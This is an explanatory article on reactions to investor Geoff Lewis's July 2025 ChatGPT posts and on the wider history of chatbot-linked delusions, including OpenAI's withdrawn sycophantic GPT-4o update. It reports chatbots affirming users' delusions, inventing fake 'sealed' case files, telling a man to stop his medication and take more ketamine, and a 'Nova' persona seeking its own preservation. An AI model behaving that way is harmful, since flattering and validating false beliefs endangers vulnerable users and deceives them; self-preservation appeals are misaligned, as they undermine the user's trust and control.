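# How technology figures reacted to OpenAI investor Geoff Lewis's ChatGPT posts in July 2025

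## What Geoff Lewis posted in July 2025

In July 2025 Geoff Lewis, a venture capitalist whose firm Bedrock had invested in OpenAI, posted a video and several ChatGPT screenshots on X (formerly Twitter). He said that a hidden "non-governmental system" had singled him out, harmed thousands of others and "extinguished" twelve lives, and that ChatGPT had recognised it too. The posts drew millions of views. Over the following week, software engineers, company founders and other investors responded publicly. Some expressed worry for Lewis, some joked, and several thought ChatGPT had contributed to his state of mind.

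The phrase "AI psychosis", or "ChatGPT psychosis", kept coming up. Psychosis itself is an established medical term. *Understanding Psychosis*, a public guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, defines it as some loss of contact with reality, which can show as delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that others do not) or disordered speech and thinking. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, for example that strangers are plotting to hurt them. Psychosis is a symptom rather than a single disease. It can result from schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, lack of sleep, some prescription medicines or drug misuse, so a diagnosis requires a professional assessment.

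Mental health experts told the Washington Post in August 2025, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also carried, that "AI psychosis" is an informal label and not a clinical diagnosis. People use it both for delusions that form during heavy chatbot use and for existing delusions that grow during it. The term was not much clearer by April 2026, when *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article about the psychiatrist John Torous, opened with the complaint that nobody can understand what is happening "until we know what the term really means".

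### The investor and his stake in OpenAI

Lewis grew up in Calgary, Canada, and became a technology entrepreneur in 2009. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund for several years before launching Bedrock, also a venture capital firm, in 2018. According to his biography on Bedrock's website, *Geoff Lewis*, he has sat on the boards of the ride-hailing company Lyft, the Latin American bank group Nu Holdings and the web-software company Vercel. The page also lists OpenAI first among Bedrock's core investments.

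In its March 2025 anniversary letter, *"In Search of Narrative Violations," seven years on*, Bedrock argues that the best returns come from investing against prevailing narratives, a common pitch in venture capital. Lewis was a conventional guest on financial television that spring. Bedrock's news page lists a 1 May interview with him on CNBC's *Squawk Box* about the economy, AI and which institutions would survive volatility, eleven weeks before he posted the video.

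The size of Bedrock's stake in OpenAI is not public. *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis*, which Wilkins published in the online magazine Futurism on 18 July 2025, collects Lewis's own statements about it. Lewis had claimed that Bedrock took part in every OpenAI financing round since the spring of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In November 2024 he wrote that he was "delighted to quadruple down" and that OpenAI had become the largest position across Bedrock's third and fourth flagship funds. Wilkins guessed that those two funds together hold hundreds of millions of dollars, but "largest position" could mean a fifth of a fund or most of it.

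Bedrock reports that its assets under management grew from $127 million at launch to more than $2 billion in 2025. That money comes largely from outside investors. A fund manager can get very rich from fees and a share of the profits, but the size of the fund does not show how much the manager is worth. Five days after his first article, Wilkins called Lewis a "billionaire investor" in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*. He gave no basis for the description, and the $2 billion under management does not establish that it is true.

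### The video of 15 July

Lewis posted the video on 15 July with the caption "It's time." Speaking to the camera, he calls it "a transmission, for the record". He says that for eight years he has been the main target of a non-governmental system that he did not create and that is "not visible, but operational". He says it inverts "signal until the person carrying it looks unstable", rather than regulating, attacking or banning anyone. He appears to mean that the system makes people who have found something true look mad.

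He also said that the system "suppresses recursion". In mathematics and programming, recursion means defining something in terms of itself, as when a procedure calls itself to solve a smaller piece of the same problem. Lewis applied the word to people, saying that the system isolates, mirrors and replaces a person who is "recursive". He told his viewers that most of them would not know what the word meant, and that he had not known either until he started what he called "my walk". He never defines it in the long passages that Wilkins transcribed.

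Lewis offered small events from office life as evidence. He described an email thread going quiet, another firm "pausing diligence" (the checks an investor makes before putting in money) and never resuming it, acquaintances asking veiled questions on someone else's behalf, and people murmuring that "he's brilliant, but something just feels off". All of these happen to investors in the normal run of business, with no system behind them.

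Doubts about the theory could also be taken as evidence for it. If the system worked by making its target look unwell, a friend who watched the video and concluded that Lewis looked unwell would be confirming the theory. Silence would confirm it too, since silence was already on the list of signs. It is hard to think of a reply from a colleague that would have counted against the claim, so the concerned messages Lewis later received were unlikely to persuade him.

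Near the end, Lewis said that a single individual had started the system with him as its first target, and that he remained its "primary fixation". He said the damage had since spread and had "negatively impacted over 7,000 lives" through disrupted funds, broken relationships and lost opportunities. He also said the system had "extinguished" 12 lives, each "fully pattern-traced", and that each death was preventable. "They weren't unstable," he said. "They were erased." In the transcribed passages, he did not name the individual or any of the 12 people, or explain how he arrived at either number.

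Some later coverage made this sound more definite than it was. Wilkins's second article describes Lewis uncovering a "non-government agency", in quotation marks, but the phrase in the video is "non-governmental system". "Agency" suggests an organization with staff and an office, while Lewis was describing something that one person had set off and that nobody could see except through its effects.

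Know Your Meme's *Geoff Lewis SCP Foundation Cyberpsychosis* (2025), an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, reported that the video had over 3 million views and 1,000 likes after a week. X can count a view when someone merely scrolls past a post, so the figure doesn't show how many people watched the whole video. The ratio of about one like per 3,000 views suggests that few viewers agreed with Lewis.

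In the video, Lewis describes a conspiracy against him. None of the transcribed passages mentions ChatGPT, which became part of the story two days later.

### The screenshots of 17 July

On 17 July Lewis posted several screenshots of ChatGPT's replies to him. He wrote in the caption that, as one of OpenAI's earliest backers, he had long used GPT as a tool in the pursuit of truth. He said that he had mapped the system over years, and that GPT had then needed only months to have "independently recognized and sealed" the same pattern, which now lived "at the root of the model". The post drew over 4 million views in five days and again about 1,000 likes, according to Know Your Meme.

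(The order of events differs between accounts. Tangermann, in *It Doesn't Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users Into Bizarre Conspiratorial Rabbit Holes*, a Futurism article from later that month, places the screenshots before the video. Know Your Meme gives a date for each post and links to both, and the copy of the video post in Wilkins's first article also carries the date of 15 July, so the video probably came first.)

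The caption claims that ChatGPT recognised the pattern independently and that the pattern now sits at the root of the model. Both claims conflict with how ChatGPT works. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. When the model writes a reply, it produces a plausible continuation of the text available to it, called its context, which includes the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. This process does not involve opening a confidential file at OpenAI, and a continuation of a user's own words is not an independent source on whether those words are true.

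A conversation does not change the model itself, but ChatGPT's memory feature can carry details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* records that the company expanded the feature on 10 April 2025. It had previously drawn on particular saved memories, but after the change it could draw on all of a user's past conversations unless the user switched it off. Someone who had spent the spring discussing sealed patterns with ChatGPT could therefore see the same vocabulary appear in a new conversation that summer, and could easily mistake it for a discovery the model had made and kept. Reporters did not establish whether Lewis had the feature on.

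One of the screenshots includes the prompt, in which Lewis told ChatGPT to return "the logged containment entry" for a "non-institutional semantic actor" whose "recursive outputs" had triggered "model-archived feedback protocols". He then told it to confirm "sealed classification" and to "exclude interpretive pathology". Lewis took it as given that the entry, the actor and the protocols existed. The last instruction is obscure, but it reads like a request to leave out any suggestion that the person involved is ill.

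One of ChatGPT's replies resembles a printout from an archive. It has an entry number, #RZ-43.112-KAPPA, and a partly blacked-out access level, with a note that the sealed classification is confirmed. It names the "involved actor" as "Mirrorthread", described as an "unbound linguistic process; non-physical entity", then gives an incident summary and a list of containment measures. In another passage, transcribed by Know Your Meme, ChatGPT told Lewis that he had begun a recursion through GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that this had triggered "a sealed internal containment event", and that the actor had received the identity "Mirrorthread". The replies are inconsistent, since Mirrorthread is a non-physical process in the first and apparently Lewis himself in the second.

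Many people on X immediately recognised the format of the screenshots from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-fiction site, running since 2008, whose stories are written as classified reports on paranormal objects. The reports come from a fictional secret organisation that captures these objects and hides them from the public. A typical story begins with an item number, a clearance level and an object class, followed by "Special Containment Procedures" and a description, with some words blacked out. Know Your Meme compared the screenshots with one of these stories, SCP-079, about a 1978 home computer on which a student's amateur AI has become conscious and is rude to people. In the story, staff must keep the computer in a double-locked room and never plug it into a phone line, a network or a wall socket.

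ChatGPT's reply to Lewis has nearly the same parts in the same places as these stories, probably because the model learned the style from such stories during training. Readers of the fiction site know from the first line that the format is a game, but the screenshots show ChatGPT using it to answer a question that Lewis, as far as anybody could tell, meant seriously.

Lewis invited others to check the replies by prompting ChatGPT themselves. "You certainly don't have to take GPT's word for it," he wrote in a post that Tangermann quotes. The post included another screenshot, in which he had asked whether "any semantic instability or pathology" had turned up in the actor's output. ChatGPT answered that Mirrorthread had gone through "tiered interpretive diagnostics" after something called Feedback Protocols A-Lock and EchoMap-9. This check was worth very little, because a stranger who typed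 in similar words might well get a similar report simply because of the wording.

Other users saw these exchanges as a clear case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because, it said, the update made the model "overly flattering or agreeable". The screenshots contain little ordinary flattery, and the passages that reporters quoted do not praise Lewis's brilliance. The model instead showed its agreement by adopting the form he requested, producing a sealed record with a serial number when he asked for a sealed record.

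### His defence and what he has said since

Lewis responded to the reaction. The Daily Dot article *I've never seen a mental illness accelerate so rapidly*, from the same week, has the fullest text of his reply. "The video wasn't a collapse," he wrote. "It was clarity— outside the bounds of permission." He said people who could not control it had called it "insanity, drugs, or delusion", and that this had "always been the move". He also said that the system was real and that he had "receipts", meaning proof.

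In another post, Lewis said he had "no current plans to drop the receipts" for his claim of twelve deaths. He said they were archived permanently in several places, and he advised the system to "pause the distortion and algorithmic suppression now".

Lewis did not respond to Futurism's requests for comment for either article. Some viewers wondered whether the posts were performance art, and Wilkins allowed for that possibility without much conviction. Lewis's defence counts against it, since he could easily have called the posts a stunt but insisted that the system was real, although a committed performer would have said the same. There is no known public diagnosis, and a psychiatrist could not make one from the video alone. The posts support, at most, the description of an apparent crisis, which is how the more careful people who reacted to them put it.

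Some people wrote that week that a chatbot had driven Lewis to a crisis, but his posts could not show that ChatGPT caused the crisis, if it was one. He dated the system's interest in him to eight years before the video, or 2017, but ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. He also wrote that he had mapped the system over "years" and that GPT had recognised it over "months". If that chronology is right, his suspicion came first, and ChatGPT confirmed it and restated it in the language of a case file. However, people who arrive at a new explanation of their lives often read it back into the past, and nobody outside has been able to check when Lewis first believed any of this.

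Tangermann noted in late July that Lewis had not posted on X since the day his messages caused alarm. Lewis next appears in an announcement that Bedrock (2025) issued on 18 September about hiring Michael Liftik, a former enforcement lawyer at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as chief legal and governance officer. It quotes Lewis, as founder and managing partner, praising Liftik's "clarity, conviction, and institutional force". The announcement does not mention the July posts, and no later public statement by Lewis about them has surfaced.

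Lewis appears to have kept his job. Bedrock's website lists him as founder and managing partner, as does F4 Fund's *Bedrock*, an investor-directory profile last researched on 1 September 2026. The profile is weak confirmation because it seems to rely heavily on Bedrock's own pages, but no report of his departure has appeared. The evidence for his claims has not appeared either.

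## Who had warned of chatbot-linked delusions before July 2025

In August 2023, almost two years before Lewis posted his video, a Danish psychiatrist published the hypothesis that a chatbot might feed a delusion. By the autumn of 2024, people who work on AI were sharing related worries on X, and in May 2025 magazines and newspapers began to print accounts from families. Some of these warnings were supported by chat logs, but others were based on little more than a hunch.

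### Psychiatrists and the therapy-chatbot study

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital, published an editorial in Schizophrenia Bulletin on 25 August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out. He asked in its title whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He began with how lifelike the conversations are. Users easily get the impression that they are talking to a person while knowing it is a machine, and Østergaard thought this contradiction could feed delusions in people who were already vulnerable. Users also cannot see how the program arrives at its replies, which leaves plenty of room for suspicion, and a chatbot may agree with a far-fetched idea.

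Østergaard had no patients to describe, so he invented scenarios. *ChatGPT psychosis* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the science news site PsyPost, recounts two of them. In one, a person believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot. In the other, a person believes they have worked out a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet from climate change. Østergaard asked clinicians to get to know the technology so that they would recognise any such cases.

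In *Chatbots and delusions*, a 2025 editorial, Østergaard writes that his 2023 concern was "merely based on speculation". In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions*, he says he had tried the chatbots himself and had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for some people.

On 6 October 2023, six weeks after the editorial, the BBC reported on a possible case in which a chatbot had encouraged a man's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The Register, a technology news site, called the chatbot his "AI girlfriend". The plot dated from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

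According to Dolan's headline, Østergaard appears to have been right. Part of his prediction was fairly safe, since people with psychosis had already built delusions around radio, television and the internet, and some were bound to do the same with chatbots. The idea that a chatbot could start a delusion, or make one worse than it would otherwise have been, was much bolder, and the editorial gave no evidence for it. Østergaard gave a fuller account of how this might happen in 2025, when he had press reports and a growing number of emails from users and their relatives to draw on. In that account, a chatbot confirms a slightly odd thought, the user takes it further, and the chatbot confirms that too.

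By April 2025, at least one study had tested how chatbots respond when somebody voices a delusion. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), mainly from Stanford University, asked whether a large language model could replace a therapist. They first reviewed ten documents that guide or train therapists in the US and Britain, and used them to list 17 features of good care. According to several of the documents, therapists should not play along with a client's delusions.

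A psychiatrist on the team then helped write ten test messages, two for each of five kinds of symptom. In one of the two delusion messages, the writer wonders why everyone is acting so normally "when I know I'm actually dead", a delusion that psychiatrists see in practice. Each message came with a yes-or-no question for judging the reply. For this one, the question was whether the reply told the person they were probably alive.

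The team gave the messages to OpenAI's GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama, either at the start of a conversation or partway through the transcript of a real therapy session. To test the models at their best, the researchers also gave them standing instructions based on the clinical guidelines. GPT-4o graded the replies. To check its grading, two members of the team graded 100 of the replies by hand, and their grades agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's.

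Sixteen human therapists who took the same test responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the newer Llama models scored below 80% and did worst on delusions. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to the delusion messages only about 45% of the time, although the models handled mania correctly almost every time. All the models' replies to the person who claimed to be dead included a request to hear more, but none stated that the person was alive.

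The five commercial therapy chatbots the team tried did worse than GPT-4o, answering about half of the messages appropriately. Noni, the chatbot of the support site 7 Cups, replied to the "dead" message by saying that the user seemed to have "some difficult feelings after passing away".

Two messages are a small sample of delusions, and since every model failed one of them, the 45% depends heavily on the other. Moore and colleagues also concede that a test message inserted into an existing transcript can seem unrelated to what came before, which may make the replies less typical. A more important limitation for the question of chatbot-linked delusions is that no patients took part. The experiment shows that models often fail to challenge a delusion, but not what happens to a person who then talks to one for weeks. Futurism's headline on 12 June blurred this distinction by saying that "therapist"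 chatbots were encouraging users' schizophrenic delusions, when the researchers had written the messages themselves.

Moore and colleagues did know of one randomised trial of a language model as therapist, in which people who used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list. But the trial had screened out anyone with psychosis, and clinicians read all of Therabot's messages and corrected the bad ones, so it gives very little reassurance about people who use ChatGPT without supervision.

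### What people in AI were posting

In September 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked on X why all the "LLM whisperers" he saw there also appeared to be insane. He meant hobbyists who spend long hours coaxing unusual behaviour out of language models.

On 27 October, Yudkowsky offered a theory of how a model could reinforce a user's false belief about it. A user might become convinced, for instance, that the model has absorbed the personality of Rasputin. Because the model tends to show users what they want to see, it starts to produce Rasputin-like text. This rewards the user for paying closer attention, and over time the user gets very good at drawing out such text, which feels like progress towards the truth. In a postscript, Yudkowsky speculated that this kind of exploration might have driven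 some people into clinical psychosis.

Yudkowsky's post is a good description of the loop that Østergaard set out the following year, and it came before the first wave of press reports of such cases. But he was guessing from people's public behaviour online. He had no patient or diagnosis to go on, and enthusiasts who write strange things on X are often just enjoying themselves.

David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist who runs an AI safety programme for the British government's research agency ARIA, gave a blunter warning a month later. On 26 November 2024, he urged people to think seriously about ending all contact with language models released after September that year. He compared this to advising people to cancel their meetings in February 2020, when Covid was already spreading but most of them had not yet noticed.

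Dalrymple's worry was somewhat different from Østergaard's. Anthropic had released a new version of its chatbot Claude on 22 October, and many users found it much more emotionally perceptive than earlier models. Some were using it as a therapist, and one OpenAI researcher wrote that he could "barely talk to most humans" after his constant sessions with it. So the argument that week was mainly about seduction and dependence, and it centred on Claude rather than ChatGPT. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested the milder precaution of using these models only with other people present or reading along. Neither he nor Dalrymple pointed to cases of psychosis.

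On 13 March 2025, Tyler Alterman, who had been warning Claude's admirers since November, posted a story about ChatGPT and a family member he called Bob. According to Alterman, ChatGPT had begun calling itself "Nova" in its conversations with Bob and insisted that he help it preserve itself. The story drew about 1,500 reposts and more than 500 replies. Outsiders had no way to check this second-hand account of one person under a false name, but unlike Yudkowsky's and Dalrymple's warnings, it described a particular conversation with a particular product.

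Dalrymple replied the same day that the name Nova was no coincidence, and that he regarded such personas as real things that would have a growing influence on the world. A more ordinary explanation is that copies of one model often produce similar names when given similar prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, covered the story and the arguments about it in "Going Nova" on 19 March.

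### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Earlier warnings were mostly about what some users might do with a chatbot. A problem with the chatbot itself became public after OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, outlines how the company trains its models. OpenAI takes a model that has learned to continue text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Some signals measure whether a response is correct, others whether it is safe or whether users like it. The finished model's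 character depends a good deal on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to press thumbs-up when a reply agrees with them. OpenAI thinks that the new signal, combined with changes to how the model used memory and recent data, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

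OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on 25 April that it "glazes too much", slang for overdoing flattery. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas".

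Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance liked it. None of the checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 2 May, ten weeks before its investor Geoff Lewis posted his screenshots, OpenAI published a longer account, which says that sycophantic behaviour can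 raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

The update can't explain all of that spring's cases, because some came before it. Alterman's story came six weeks earlier. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a complaint made to the US Federal Trade Commission in March. A woman told the regulator that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" and that ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication. The Stanford-led test, in which GPT-4o failed to challenge delusions, used a version from November 2024. The update made this existing tendency worse for a few days, and the tendency remained after OpenAI withdrew the update.

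### What reporters found in May and June

On 29 April, while OpenAI was still restoring the old model, a Reddit user started a thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". Miles Klee of Rolling Stone followed it up and on 4 May published an article about people who had lost partners and relatives to what the headline called "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies".

Tangermann, who summarised the article for Futurism, describes users who insisted they had been chosen for sacred missions on behalf of a sentient AI or some cosmic power. Dolan describes a teacher whose long-time partner came to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor. It gave the partner titles such as "spiral starchild" and "river walker", and urged them to outgrow human relationships.

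Almost all of this evidence came from people close to the chatbot users. A spouse can reliably describe a change in someone's behaviour but is much less reliable about its cause. The teacher could report what the messages said, but couldn't know what state their partner would have been in without the messages.

Futurism's reporter Maggie Harrison Dupré published a longer investigation on 10 June, again with families as the main sources. Her colleague Al-Sibai followed it with an article about people who had stopped taking their psychiatric medication while obsessed with ChatGPT. This is a more concrete danger than most of the spiritual material, because stopping such medication can cause a relapse whether or not the person believes the chatbot's spiritual claims.

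On 28 June the magazine published *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"*. In the passages that the technology site Slashdot reproduced, families describe broken marriages, lost jobs, homelessness, and relatives committed to psychiatric hospitals or jailed. The magazine says one man descended into delusion over ten days and had a "frightening break with reality".

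Futurism also consulted psychiatrists about its material. Joseph Pierre, a San Francisco psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, told the magazine that he had seen similar cases among his own patients. This went further than Østergaard had in 2023, because Pierre was describing real people he had examined. But his remark to a reporter gave other doctors none of the detail that a published case report would.

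Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told Futurism that the problem was the business model: "The incentive is to keep you online." OpenAI's account of the April update only partly supports her. The company blamed a signal that measured approval rather than time spent, and a reply can earn a thumbs-up without keeping anyone online longer. However, OpenAI says it looks at "usage patterns" when it tests a new model on a small group of users, so how much people use ChatGPT played some part in its decisions.

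The most widely circulated case appeared in the New York Times on 13 June, when Kashmir Hill wrote about Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had found ChatGPT useful for ordinary work. In May he asked it about the theory that we live in a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him that "this world wasn't built for you" and that he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake others up.

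For the next week Torres believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. He told ChatGPT which drugs he was taking, and it instructed him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine (an anaesthetic that can make people feel detached from reality) and have as little contact with other people as possible. He did as it said. When he asked whether he could fly if he jumped off a 19-storey building fully believing he could, ChatGPT told him he would not fall. He spent up to 16 hours a day in these conversations before he concluded that something was wrong.

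Hill had better evidence than most of the earlier reports did. She could quote ChatGPT's side of the conversation, and Torres was alive and willing to talk about it. He and his mother both told her that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. Torres also had these conversations after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update.

Gruber (2025), a technology writer, objected on his blog Daring Fireball the same day. He accepted that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but saw "zero evidence" that it had caused them. He pointed out that Torres had raised the simulation idea himself, and said that a man on sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and ketamine did not sound entirely stable to begin with. He said the story had some "Reefer Madness vibes", a reference to the 1936 film about the horrors of marijuana.

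Gruber was right about the limits of the evidence. A mother's account is weaker evidence than a medical record, and a delusion that appears after heavy ChatGPT use could have appeared anyway. His argument from the prescriptions is weaker, since many people take medication for sleep or anxiety and never lose touch with reality. He also passed over the advice about drugs too quickly. Lack of sleep and drug misuse can both trigger psychosis, and ChatGPT had told a man in trouble to stop taking his sleeping pills and take more ketamine. That advice could have made him much worse, no matter who first mentioned the simulation.

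Rolling Stone reported another case from that month, in which a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness believed he had met a sentient being named "Juliet" through ChatGPT. He came to think that OpenAI had taken her away from him, and what he did next led to a death. Aarhus University dates the article to June 2024, apparently a mistake for 2025. Nobody disputes that he was ill before he met "Juliet", so his case is relevant to whether a chatbot can worsen an illness but provides little evidence on whether it can start one.

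Views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial, the original warning, rose from roughly 100 a month to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Dolan links the rise partly to the GPT-4o update, but the news coverage is the likelier reason because OpenAI had withdrawn the update before May.

### The last weeks before the video

Wilkins writes in his article of 23 July that the technology industry and its financial backers had until recently said little about chatbot-linked delusions. That is broadly fair for executives and investors, apart from OpenAI's two posts about its own mistake, but researchers and writers around the industry had said a fair amount.

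Yudkowsky responded to the New York Times story the day it came out, arguing that ChatGPT's encouragement of a man's delusions disproved the idea that language models are "aligned by default", meaning well-behaved without any special effort from their makers. On 10 July, the user JustisMills posted "So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT" on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. The post addressed people who believed they had brought a conscious being to life in their chat window.

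Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, writes mostly about how to get good work out of AI and is generally enthusiastic about it. On 13 July, two days before Lewis posted his video, he wrote that he was "starting to think" that sycophancy would prove a bigger problem than hallucinations, the field's word for facts that a model makes up. A user can look up an invented fact, but has less reason to check a reply that agrees with what they already believe. Mollick cited no cases to support his hunch.

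## What technology figures said that week

Most of the known remarks about Lewis from people in the technology industry come from two Futurism articles by Wilkins. He quoted four people in the first, published on 18 July, three days after the video. He quoted eight more in the second, published on 23 July, although a saved copy is dated October 2026. Some others come from a talk show, a newsletter and Know Your Meme's record of posts on X.

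### Worry about Lewis

Jason Calacanis and Alex Wilhelm discussed the video on This Week in Startups, a podcast for start-up founders, in the episode *Thinking Machines’ RECORD seed round, VC Geoff Lewis, and MORE* (2025). Calacanis, the host, is also an investor who, according to the podcast, took early stakes in more than 400 companies, including Uber and Robinhood. He said people were trying to work out whether Lewis was doing performance art "or if he's going through an episode", and that he couldn't tell which. He found the video "kind of disturbing even to watch", wished Lewis well and said "someone needs to get him help".

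Wilhelm, a journalist who co-hosts the show, said there was "zero shame in getting help". If the video was not performance art, he hoped the people around Lewis would "grab him in a big old hug" and take him somewhere he could get support. The segment lasted less than seven minutes, including an advertisement, and the hosts then discussed how founders can look after their mental health.

Wilkins presents this conversation as a sign that Lewis's peers "were quick to make the same connection" as Futurism had between Lewis and the earlier ChatGPT cases. But in the remarks he quotes, the hosts discuss how unwell Lewis seemed on video without saying why, and neither mentions ChatGPT. They may not have known that Lewis used it. An older version of the This Week in Startups website dates the episode to 16 July, the day before Lewis posted his screenshots, while a newer page on the site dates it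 to 17 July.

Wilkins gives no dates for the replies from the eight people in the second article, but places Lewis's posts in the previous week. The replies therefore fall somewhere between 15 and 23 July.

Hish Bouabdallah, a software engineer who had worked at Apple, Coinbase, Lyft and Twitter, was one of those who responded. "If you're a friend or family, please check on him," he wrote about Lewis's thread. "He doesn't seem alright." Lewis had once sat on Lyft's board, but Bouabdallah wrote as if he didn't know him. Jordan Burgess, a software engineer and AI start-up founder, also wrote as if he didn't know Lewis. He asked Lewis's friends to contact him directly and said he assumed Lewis had "a wide network here".

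A caption in the first Futurism article refers to concern from "friends in the industry", and Know Your Meme similarly attributes the comments to Lewis's colleagues and friends. Neither article identifies anyone it quotes as a friend, a relative or a colleague at Bedrock. People who knew Lewis well could have phoned him, so their absence from X doesn't show that they didn't care.

### Jokes

Travis Fischer, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Microsoft, wrote, "This is like Kanye being off his meds but for the tech industry." People had publicly discussed the rapper Kanye West's mental health for years. The joke implies that Lewis had an illness and had stopped treating it, but nobody had shown either.

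Wilkins thought there was fear beneath the humour. He suggested that if a few too many prompts could undo a rich investor, everyone else had reason to worry. That is Wilkins's interpretation, and Fischer's one line doesn't show whether Fischer was worried.

The most popular jokes came from fans of the SCP Foundation, a horror-fiction site whose format the screenshots resembled, and from other X users with no obvious connection to the industry. On 19 July, a user called tilehopper wrote that the SCP Foundation had accidentally created a "cognitohazard" for language models, and that the models had given a "techbro" cyberpsychosis. In SCP stories, a cognitohazard harms people who perceive it. The user called this "the most SCP thing that ever happened", and the post had over 29,000 likes within three days.

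Another account, site_42, run by someone who makes SCP content, joked the same day that an entrepreneur was afraid of being erased from reality because he had been talking to an AI that had scraped SCP stories. The joke got more than 9,000 likes in a day. Someone else brought up a May 2024 post whose writer had guessed that the SCP site "almost certainly did something radically weird to the global dataset", and said it had aged well.

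The Daily Dot described the social media reactions to the video as "swift and compassionate". Many of the replies to Lewis were compassionate, but most likes went to other posts. The most popular serious post in Know Your Meme's entry had 1,200 likes after five days, while tilehopper's joke had about 24 times as many after three.

The Daily Dot's headline, about a mental illness that accelerates "so rapidly", can also mislead. The phrase comes from an X user, Laura Matsue, who was writing about how many people had told her they knew somebody in a state of delusion because of ChatGPT, not about Lewis. She was passing on what she had heard about people she hadn't necessarily met.

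### Corrections addressed to Lewis

Austen Allred, an investor and the founder and chief executive of Gauntlet AI, a programme that trains engineers in AI, replied to Lewis on 17 July, the day Lewis posted the screenshots. "Respectfully, Geoff," he wrote, "this level of inference is not a way you should be using ChatGPT." Allred seems to have meant that Lewis was reading far too much into ChatGPT's replies, rather than using "inference" in its usual AI sense of running a trained model.

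He added that models like ChatGPT tend to hallucinate and can link a user's material to things that do not exist. Know Your Meme and The Daily Dot both included his last sentence, that ChatGPT is "still simply generating the next token", but Wilkins left it out. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model writes one token at a time.

The warning was sound, but the last sentence is a weak argument for it. ChatGPT also produces its correct answers one token at a time, so users can't use that fact to decide which answers to distrust. A better reason to distrust these replies was that Lewis had introduced the idea of a hidden system in his own prompt, and no outside source supported it.

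Burgess was blunter. "This isn't as deep as you think it is," he told Lewis, adding that ChatGPT would write "semi-coherent gibberish if you ask it to". He then told Lewis more gently not to worry, that he could "come out of it", and that the healthy thing would be to step away and spend more time with people. Burgess assumed that Lewis needed to step away from the chatbot, which he could not know, but the advice would have done little harm if he was wrong.

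The same day, TBPN, a live technology talk show, devoted a segment to whether AI was causing breakdowns. One of its hosts, John Coogan, discussed another user, whom a model had apparently told that he had made a breakthrough in theoretical physics. Coogan said the man should have pasted the material into a fresh conversation with a different model and asked whether he was really onto something. This is a better test than Lewis's proposal that strangers type similar prompts into ChatGPT, because it asks for criticism outside the earlier conversation. It isn't foolproof, since a second model can be sycophantic too.

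### Three explanations of what had happened

On 17 July, Max Spero, the chief executive of an AI firm, wrote that ChatGPT had started "spitting out SCP-style roleplay" and that its memory feature seemed to be playing a large part in keeping the hallucination going from one conversation to the next. His post had over 234,000 views after five days, compared with about 56,000 for Allred's.

In a second post, Spero said that Lewis didn't seem to understand ChatGPT's memory and believed that anyone could reproduce his results. If memory was responsible, someone else typing the same prompt might get something quite different without Lewis's months of accumulated material. Spero also asked whether Lewis was "completely isolated from friends and family", which he could not tell from the posts alone.

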